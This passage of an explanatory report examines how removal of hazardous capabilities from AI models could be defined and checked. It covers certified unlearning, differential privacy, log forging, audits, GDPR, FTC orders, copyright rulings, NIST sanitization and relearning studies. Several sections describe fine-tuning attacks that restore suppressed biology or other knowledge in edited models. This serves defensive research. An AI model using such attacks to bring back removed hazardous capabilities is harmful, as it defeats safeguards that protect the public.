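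The researchers reached $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ while deleting a random 10% of the training data. Their networks were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The noisy stage reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost nothing, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then brought it back. The better version reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, while retraining from scratch took 30. The advantage shrank as the computing budget grew, and the researchers accept that retraining may be the better choice when enough compute is available.

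They attribute the fast recovery to useful information that survives the noise. But little seems likely to survive in the run they plot, where each noisy step also halved the weights. After 30 such steps, the original weights would have shrunk to about a billionth of their size, and the added noise would be larger than the original weights were. The certificate may be easy to obtain in this case mainly because the procedure is close to retraining from scratch.

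Another procedure, rewind-to-delete, returns to a checkpoint saved during training, resumes training without the forget set, and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers only training in which every step uses the whole data set, and the noise it requires grows exponentially with the length of training. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) ran it on CIFAR-100, an image data set with 100 classes. Because of these restrictions, their starting model had an accuracy of about 4%, compared with about 55% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

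### Noise over eight billion weights

A language model with 8 billion weights is 400,000 times the size of the larger network that Koloskova and colleagues built from scratch. The noise formula gives an idea of what that does. Suppose somebody had proved that $\Delta$ is 0.01 for such a model, and the developer wants $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{0.01}{0.5}\sqrt{2\ln(125{,}000)} \approx 0.097$$

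for each weight. The total length of the noise vector is about $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of weights, or

$$0.097 \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^9} \approx 8{,}700$$

The noise would be nearly a million times as long as the 0.01 gap it hides. Only the part of the noise that lies along the gap hides it, and that part is about 0.097, or ten times the gap. But the developer doesn't know the gap's direction, and could close the gap if they did, so they have to add the same amount of noise in all 8 billion directions. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) has the same effect in its accuracy guarantee, which gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{e^2 + \sigma^2 d}$ on the expected distance from the ideal weights, for an estimation error $e$ and $d$ weights. When $d$ is large, $\sigma^2 d$ is much larger than $e^2$.

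How much damage noise of a given length would do depends on how large the weights are and how much the model's answers change with them. If a typical weight were around 0.02, noise of 0.097 per weight would be about five times as large as the weight itself, and the model would probably produce gibberish. Reducing the noise to 0.001 per weight would require a $\Delta$ of about 0.0001.

The figure of 0.01 is also very optimistic. Spread evenly over 8 billion weights, it allows a difference of only about one ten-millionth per weight between the estimate and the retrained model. The bounds that Zhang and colleagues computed for far smaller networks were in the tens or higher. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against estimating a language model's retrained weights and adding noise once to cover the error.

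The formula does not rule out a certificate for a language model, because it gives an amount of noise that is sufficient but may not be necessary, and tighter formulas need somewhat less. A developer can also fine-tune on the retain set after adding the noise, as Koloskova and colleagues did, without weakening the guarantee. It is not known how well this would repair a model with billions of weights, and they list the number of weights as a limitation of their method. A developer could instead add noise to only a small part of the model, but the proof would then require that the rest had never been trained on the forget set, which amounts to data filtering for most of the model.

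### From one record to a whole subject

Differential privacy can provide the guarantee in advance. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probabilities of the models it can produce. Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained this way needs no unlearning procedure. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer can leave the weights as they are, because the model already resembles one trained without that record.

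This works for one record, but a hazardous subject takes up many. If training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for a single record, the standard result for a group of $k$ records, which Koloskova and colleagues use, is

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$$

Suppose the developer trained the biology model with a strict $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per record. For a forget set of 100 papers, the guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$ about 2.2 million times larger than the per-record $\delta$. For 10,000 papers, $\varepsilon$ is 1,000 and the guarantee is worthless. To get $\varepsilon = 1$ for all 10,000, the developer would need $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ per record, and the noise would ruin the model long before $\varepsilon$ got that low. Koloskova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small network on fixed image features for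 CIFAR-100. Private training never passed 20% accuracy, even with a loose $\varepsilon$ of 50 for the group, while their method reached 60% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn whatever many records have in common, so better mathematics would not remove the problem. If a thousand papers describe related ways of making a toxin, a differentially private model can learn the general method from all of them while depending very little on any one paper. The model can therefore meet the privacy guarantee and still have the dangerous capability.

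Procedures that are given the records to delete before they edit the model can do better, but a larger forget set usually still means more error, noise or computation. In the bound of Guo and colleagues, the leftover slope grows with the square of the number of examples deleted together, so the bound for deleting 1,000 papers in one batch is about a million times the bound for deleting one. Deleting the papers one at a time makes the bound grow only in proportion to their number, but requires a new curvature calculation for each. The error bound of Basaran and colleagues contains a similar squared term. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns models that many computers train together, also has such a term in its bound, and doubling the forget set there quadruples the noise.

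Some researchers therefore report a method's deletion capacity. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) uses the term for the largest number of records that a method can delete, at a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, within a fixed tolerance. For a hazardous capability, this number would have to cover every document in the forget set at once. The noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues is the exception. Its proof allows for any forget set because the method assumes the worst about the original weights and masks all of them with noise, however many documents the developer wants to delete.

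### What an auditor could check

If a developer publishes the edited biology model with a certificate, a regulator cannot confirm the certificate from the published weights alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can arrive at the same weights with or without a given example.

Each training step averages over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer who has logged every training step can therefore replace each batch that contained a forbidden document with one that lacks it but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. The edited log then describes a training run that never used the document but ends at the original weights. An inspector who recomputes the steps will find small discrepancies, but has to tolerate those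 anyway because different computer chips round numbers differently. The developer can thus claim to have unlearned the document without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they carried it out with standard models and data sets.

They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that this invalidates the approximate methods of the time. The first conclusion is right and fits the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, which also applies to procedures. The second is too broad. It holds for methods that claim success only because the edited weights are close to retrained ones, but not for methods proven to satisfy the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition.

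Forging a log matters less for a dangerous capability than for privacy. A developer who forges a log cheats the person who asked for their record to be deleted. But if the biology model can help someone build a weapon, it is dangerous whether or not different documents could have produced the same weights, and a regulator can test for that ability without knowing how the model was trained. However, examining the weights cannot give the regulator the certificate's guarantee about attacks that nobody has tried.

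To verify the guarantee, the regulator needs the developer's records. The regulator can have mathematicians check the proof, and then check whether its assumptions hold for this model. The assumptions can be checked for Koloskova and colleagues' method, where they are steps in a program, but not for Zhang and colleagues' method, where one of them is a constant that nobody can measure. The regulator must also confirm that the developer ran the stated program on the stated data and drew the noise honestly, while keeping the random numbers from the public. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it ran a program correctly.

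An auditor who can run the developer's procedure can also test it statistically. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside a pool of examples, added a random half to the training data, trained a model, and used the procedure to unlearn that half. They then tried to guess from the edited model which examples had been in the training data. If the guesses are right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ allows, the true $\varepsilon$ must be higher.

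On CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon$ was at least 81.5 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set and at least 142.5 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the latter to the method's proof requiring a convex loss, but Zhang and colleagues expressly deny that it does. The result doesn't refute the certificate, since the test assumes a $\delta$ of zero and the certificate allows at least 0.1, but it does confirm that the certificate guarantees little.

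A good score on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one. The method of Koloskova and colleagues scored close to zero even with settings that guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, so either the method works far better than its proof can show or the test misses a great deal. A method with no proof, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, scored 0.17 on passages of Shakespeare but 79.5 on CIFAR-100.

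The test also requires a lot of compute. Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained and edited a model 60 times to audit each method that lacked a proof, and the settings they give for the noisy fine-tuning method imply about 1,100 runs. They could do this because their models were small. A developer with enough compute to train a large language model even twice could use the second run to retrain it without the forget set.

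## Removal as the law and official standards define erasure

Privacy regulators, courts and standards bodies already have to decide whether information is gone, and they do it without retraining a model for comparison. Many of their rules depend on how hard it would be to recover the information. They wrote most of these rules for personal records, creative works and old hard drives, so the rules only partly fit a hazardous capability.

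### The right to erasure in the GDPR

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. They can require a company to delete their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. The right has exceptions for purposes such as free expression, public health and scientific research. If the company has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it that the person wants it deleted. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

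The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but its definition of personal data indirectly indicates what counts as erasure. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, excludes anonymous information. Under the recital, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else to identify them. If a hospital deletes the name from a patient's record but leaves the birth date, postcode and a rare diagnosis, a neighbour could probably work out whose it is, so the record is still personal data. If identifying the patient would take years of work and records that nobody can get, the data is anonymous and the hospital may keep it.

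Erasure can therefore satisfy the law even if recovery remains possible. Whether it does depends on who might attempt the recovery, what they could use, and whether they would plausibly go to the trouble.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that weights can be personal data even though they are only numbers, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in them and someone may be able to extract it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Regulators have to judge most others case by case.

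A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. These conditions roughly match the weight-holding and query-only adversaries. The EDPB accepts that an output filter, for example, may reduce what people can obtain through queries without affecting direct extraction. Suppression alone would therefore fail the test if someone could reasonably obtain the weights and extract the data.

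When regulators decide which means are reasonably likely to be used, they should consider the training data, the model, the training procedure, any extra information an attacker would need, and how much money and time getting it would take. They should also allow for advances in technology and for people who get access by accident or theft. Their conclusion can differ between a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download, because an unknown number of people may attack the downloadable model with an unknown range of methods.

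Unlike indistinguishability, the EDPB's test makes no comparison with a retrained reference model. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a person's website, but a news article in the remaining data gives the same home address. The retrained model would satisfy the strictest definition of indistinguishability but would fail the EDPB's test if it repeated the address. Another model might show obvious signs of editing and still pass the EDPB's test because nobody could extract the address from it. Not relying on a retrained reference is an advantage of the legal approach for hazardous capabilities, since that reference may itself be dangerous.

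### The evidence that regulators should look for

The developer must show that the model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm this from the developer's documents and other evidence, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to show compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

Much of the evidence the EDPB suggests concerns what happened before and during training. Regulators should look at which sources the developer chose or excluded, whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. They should use audits or code reviews to check that engineers built the model as planned. The developer's documentation should ideally include a threat model, the ratio of training data to weights, and reports of who tested the model, how, and with what results. The ratio matters because a model with many weights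 and little data has more room to memorise individual records.

The EDPB also wants developers to attack their own models, for instance by trying to reconstruct training records or to determine whether a given person's data was in the training set. It warns that passing a test based on well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The same limit applies to every test of an edited biology model. No item on the list is conclusive, and more can be added.

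Unlearning isn't on the EDPB's list of evidence that a model is anonymous. The opinion mentions unlearning and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" elsewhere, among the measures that can reduce the effect on people when a company processes their data without consent. A developer could presumably still offer unlearning as evidence of anonymity, but would have to show that it worked.

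### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

Regulators can fine a developer that trained on personal data unlawfully, or order it to erase part of the data set. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so regulators may consider how serious the breach was, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining.

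The EDPB describes three scenarios for the later use of a model trained unlawfully on personal data. In the first, the model still contains personal data and the same company keeps using it. Whether that use is lawful depends on the circumstances. If the company relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground that doesn't require consent, regulators should count the unlawful training against it.

In the second scenario, a company other than the developer uses the model. Regulators should consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. This could affect a business that downloads and runs an open-weight model, since it can't assume that the developer obeyed the law.

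In the third case, the developer trains the model unlawfully, then makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can demonstrate that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The finished model's legal position therefore depends on what people can extract from it, although regulators can still act against the developer for the original training.

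### The law in late 2026

The Court of Justice of the EU refined the test for personal data in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent a consulting firm comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español, with codes in place of names. Only the agency could match the codes to people. The court held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, as Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the judgment also guides the interpretation of the GDPR because the two laws define personal data identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements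 and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

By this reasoning, the same weights might be personal data for a developer that has kept the training records and anonymous for a customer who cannot connect the model's output to anyone. This distinction helps a developer less if it publishes its weights, because anyone could obtain them, including people who have the information needed to identify someone.

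The European Commission proposed a similar rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would be personal data only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly weaken protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, deleted the proposed rule from a compromise text in May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The position the Council agreed in October keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

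The October text would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and run AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already do so, although the legal basis has been disputed. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027. For now, Recital 26 and the EDPB's opinion are the best guide to what a developer must show.

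### Orders to destroy the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models, which avoids the question of what a model retains. One of these companies, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app and had used faces from its customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model or algorithm that it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

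The FTC obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, had collected the children's data without proper parental consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy the models and algorithms they had built with the data.

These orders are far easier to enforce than any definition of unlearning, because the FTC only needs to establish that the company trained the model on the forbidden data. It doesn't have to examine the weights, estimate anyone's influence on them or choose a value of $\varepsilon$. Complying with an order also destroys everything else the model learned, which removes any incentive to misuse data but would defeat the purpose of editing the biology model.

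The orders also depend on where a model's data came from, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is. A company under such an order can lawfully collect new data and train another model with the same abilities. Most of the papers in the biology model's forget set would probably have been published lawfully in scientific journals, so an order of this kind would not apply to the model.

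### Whether weights contain a copy

Copyright law more directly raises the question of what a model contains, and in November 2025 two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court found the company's models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers and considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court thought it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics only as probability values, because European law covers copies in any form.

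In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court treated the lyrics in the weights and the lyrics in an answer as separate reproductions. An output filter would presumably keep the lyrics out of answers but leave them in the weights, so suppression would not be enough. The court also considered the user's effort. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers because simple prompts had produced them, but responsibility can pass to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer. The case summary records that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and that an appeal is pending in Munich's higher regional court.

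The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of Justice dismissed Getty's main remaining copyright claim. In a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge held that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training.

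The two rulings conflict less than this suggests, because the courts heard different arguments. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had trained the model in the UK. GEMA had shown the Munich court recognisable lyrics produced by the model in its case. A court could consistently find that one model has memorised certain songs and that another contains none of the disputed photographs.

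Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, on a point that a High Court judge described as having "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal concerns whether a model has to store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy of it. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful because of how the developer made it, whatever its weights contain. That would bring English copyright law closer to the FTC's approach.

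The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but preserve a recognisable picture or song. The comparison works well for memorised songs but much less well for a capability, because knowing how to make a toxin has no original to compare with the model's answers.

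An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its model Gemini gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would give developers a strong reason to filter their models' answers.

### Grading erasure by the attacker's effort

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines, SP 800-88, on wiping, or "sanitizing", hard drives and other storage media. They define sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", and they distinguish three levels of sanitization.

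| Level | What it should withstand | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery techniques that don't involve taking the device apart | Overwriting the data with ordinary write commands |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | The drive's built-in sanitizing commands, or strong magnetic fields for magnetic media |
| Destroy | The same laboratory techniques, with the device left unusable | Shredding, melting or burning |

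Under the 2014 edition, the choice between them depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the device will leave the organisation's control. Clearing is enough for a drive that holds low-sensitivity data and stays in the building, but the organisation should purge the drive before passing it to someone else. If the data is highly sensitive and the drive is leaving, the organisation should destroy it. A 2025 revision kept the three levels and left most device-specific instructions to other standards.

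NIST also accepts a method called cryptographic erase. If everything on a drive has been encrypted from the start, the owner can sanitize the drive by destroying the key. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but breaking good encryption would take far more computing power than anyone has. Information can therefore count as erased while it is still physically present, as long as there is good reason to believe that nobody can recover it.

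Suppression, like encryption, leaves the information in place, but there is weaker evidence that the information is hard to recover. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the standard ciphers, while eight training examples were enough to undo much of Proud and Fram's narrowest edits. Something like the "clear" level may be realistic for an edited model, since it only requires withstanding simple recovery attempts. The "purge" level would require the model to withstand the best fine-tuning methods available.

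### What carries over to hazardous capabilities

The most useful idea in these rules is that whether something counts as erased depends on who might try to recover it and what resources they would need. A definition based on this idea is achievable because it doesn't require recovery to be impossible. It can also be meaningful for open-weight models, because both the EDPB and NIST expect more protection for something that is leaving its owner's control. The rule that the developer must produce the evidence also carries over to capability removal, as does the warning that a test covers only the attacks someone has tried.

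Neither the GDPR nor copyright law is aimed at hazardous capabilities. The GDPR protects people, so a developer could comply by removing every author's name and address from what the biology model learned from the hazardous papers. The model would then be anonymous but just as dangerous. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. A model that had memorised the lyrics of a harmless pop song would break the law in Munich, but one that explained a hazardous method in its own words might not infringe anyone's copyright.

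Personal data and song lyrics are also easier to specify than a hazardous capability. An inspector can search a model's answers for a particular address or verse, but nobody has a complete list of the facts and skills, alone or in combination, that would help someone build a biological weapon. Bogen and colleagues argue that even for privacy and copyright, the law's aims are hard to translate into unlearning methods.

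The meaning of "reasonable" effort would also have to change. Suppose an attacker could extract a stranger's old address from a model by spending $2,000 on fine-tuning. A regulator might decide that nobody is reasonably likely to do this, since there are cheaper ways to find an address. But the same $2,000 would hardly deter a group trying to start an epidemic. The test in Recital 26 is based on how likely people are to use a method, and includes little about how much harm would follow. NIST's approach fits better here because it requires more protection for more sensitive data. A definition with a stated attack budget would go further by specifying the resources that the protection must withstand.

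The EDPB tells regulators to take technological progress into account. A company that hosts its own model can respond to such progress by testing the model again each year and withdrawing it if a better attack appears. A company that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so its judgement that the capability has been removed must hold for as long as the capability remains dangerous.

NIST's task is easier than an AI developer's in two further ways. Most people who wipe a drive don't need to preserve anything on it, so they can overwrite every part and then read it back to check. The developer of the biology model wants to keep nearly everything, and reading the weights doesn't reveal what the model can do. Recovery also has a clear meaning for a drive. Nobody would conclude that the wiping had failed because someone copied a deleted file back onto the drive from another computer. When an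 adversary fine-tunes an edited model on biology papers and the capability returns, some of it may have survived in the weights and some may have come from the papers. A rule based only on the adversary's total effort doesn't separate the two.

### The EU's Code of Practice

One official document that does deal with hazardous capabilities is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories must assess, among other dangers, whether such a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model from this assessment. The Act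 frees open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

Signatories to the Code undertake to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. They must also take account of how they plan to release the model. A signatory would therefore struggle to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model if its only safeguard were refusal training that cheap fine-tuning could undo. The Code suggests measures such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and initially withholding the weights, but it doesn't prescribe any of them or require developers to remove a capability.

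Signatories must also protect their weights against theft, but this duty ends when they publish the weights or securely delete them. The Code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a published model's safeguards must withstand. Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable and explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. One developer might therefore test its edited biology model against a day of fine-tuning on a single computer, and another against a month on a large cluster.

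## Removal as making the capability as costly to restore as to learn afresh

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) defines the "gold standard" for removing a capability as making it take about as much effort to restore as to create in a model that never developed it. Comparing the effort needed in each case is one way to judge how much of the capability survived an edit.

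The definition is easiest to use as a ratio of two costs:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{edited}}}{C_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{edited}}$ is the restoration cost, the cost of bringing the edited model's capability back to a stated level, and $C_{\text{never}}$ is the cost of bringing a model that never had the capability to the same level. Suppose 200 steps of fine-tuning return the edited biology model to its original score on a test of hazardous biology, while a model that never learned the subject needs 10,000 steps. Then $R = 200/10{,}000 = 0.02$, so an adversary who starts from the edited weights avoids 98% of the work. At a ratio of 1, starting from the edited weights saves no work.

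The natural comparison is the retrained reference, because the comparison model has to resemble the edited one in everything except the missing capability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without ever correcting their predictions of how a player responds to check. When later given this training, the models learned the skill with at most 7.5% of the data that an untrained network of the same size needed. If $C_{\text{never}}$ were the cost for an untrained network, these models would have a ratio of 0.075 or less and would seem to have kept a skill they had never been taught.

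A model that satisfies weight-space indistinguishability with a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ will have a ratio near 1, because any attack must work about as often on it as on the reference. The restoration-cost definition is more lenient, because a model can differ from the reference in obvious ways and still be just as slow to relearn the capability. It still requires training a reference model, or at least a small version of one, to find the ratio's denominator.

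*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from which the ratio can be calculated for a whole subject. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They let one model learn biology normally and then applied RMU, a widely used editing method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it reads text on the subject to be removed. That model needed 13 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text to return to the baseline level. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, which gives a ratio of about 0.15. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed 92 million, which gives a ratio of about 0.14.

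The researchers' own method also needed 92 million, a ratio of about 1. It confines biology to a reserved part of the weights during training and erases that part afterwards, so a developer has to plan for it before training starts.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a related ratio that compares the compute spent on a filtered model with the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same error on the filtered subject. The ratio involves no attack, and it shows how much ability is missing at the outset but not how hard that ability would be to restore.

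### Whether other facts return

For years before DeepMind's paper, researchers had used relearning time to judge unlearning, often without a comparison model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that the number of fine-tuning steps means little without a reliable baseline, and that methods designed to slow down fine-tuning can distort that count. They devised a test in which the attacker's data cannot teach the model the answers.

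The test needs a set of independent facts, such as the years of various events. The developer tries to remove them all. The attacker then fine-tunes the edited model on some of the facts, and the tester asks it about the others. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't help anyone guess when the World Health Organization was founded, so if the model gets the second date right, that date must have remained in the weights after the edit. No amount of this fine-tuning would teach the other dates to a model that had never known them, so $C_{\text{never}}$ is effectively infinite. Any substantial recovery therefore implies a ratio of zero.

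Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the edited ones, and $Y$ for the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, even a perfect examination of the edited weights would do no better than a coin toss. This applies only to facts that the model can't work out from its other knowledge.

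They tested Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each, they fine-tuned on 628 facts and held back 157. They tried three removal methods: RMU, reversing ordinary training on the forget set, and training the model on wrong answers. They applied each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%.

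After the attack, the edited models' accuracy on the held-back facts was at least 88% of the original model's after the same fine-tuning. This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to 70%. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the held-back dates.

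The results differed for a fourth set of facts, invented names and birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but after the other two methods, accuracy on the held-back birthdays stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same attack. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, the many unlearning studies that add invented facts to an already trained model may make removal look easier than it is.

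The low birthday scores might instead have meant that the test couldn't detect hidden knowledge of birthdays. To check, the researchers taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge intact in the first. Suppression lowered accuracy to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

The test can still miss information. If an edit hid every fact in a different way, training the model to reveal some of them might not reveal the rest. The test also works only for separate facts, which is a more serious limitation for hazardous capabilities. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill it can't assess, because practice on some programming tasks helps with others. In the biology model, the test could cover isolated facts about a pathogen but not the ability to work out why an experiment failed.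 For skills, the developer still needs a comparison model.

Later editing methods have made recovery slower. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tuned three newer language models on 100 examples of hazardous biology. Models edited with older methods regained the capability quickly, while the paper's own method, LOCUS, slowed recovery significantly. Slower recovery raises the ratio's numerator, but the ratio would be near 1 only if recovery were about as slow as learning the subject for the first time.

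### Recovery without any of the forgotten data

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied recovery in image classifiers small enough that they could also train a reference model. Their forget set contained 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. The reference model, retrained without these pictures, recognised about half of them. The original model did no better after editing with several standard methods, so by that measure the edits had worked.

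The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, which means the models needed no forgotten examples to regain the capability. The retrained model stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the edited models cannot have learned to recognise the forgotten pictures from the retained ones.

The effect appeared only with unusual pictures. A retrained model still recognises nearly all typical aeroplanes, so there is little to recover. This suggests that the finding applies best to things a model has to memorise, and less to general principles that it can infer from its remaining data. The effect also appears in chess models. Marosi and Antal applied a common unlearning method to models that had learned to respond to check, then resumed training without any examples of such responses. Within 12 steps,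 the models gave safe moves 81–91% of the combined probability they assigned to safe and unsafe moves. Models that had never learned the skill improved by less than three percentage points.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which edits resist recovery. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and edited weights,

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{edited}} \rVert_2$$

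and found that the methods most vulnerable to recovery had barely moved the weights. More resistant methods had moved them further. The researchers also mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For the vulnerable methods, the mixtures worked well all the way from one model to the other. Between the original and the retrained model, accuracy collapsed partway, which indicates that the two lie in separate valleys of the error surface. Distance was the better predictor, since one method created such a barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted recovery less well.

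They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another rewards the model for moving away from its original weights. Both made recovery much harder than the existing methods did, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Distance from the original weights is a useful warning sign, but it can't define removal. A developer could move the weights a long way by reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, without changing the network's behaviour or making the capability harder to restore. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis of networks that have learned to rely on a shortcut, that successful unlearning requires particular features to weaken and others to emerge, so moving away from the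 original model in an arbitrary direction isn't enough. One standard method, which increases the error on the forget set, eventually reaches the right balance of features but takes nearly as much training as starting from scratch.

### Training a fresh student

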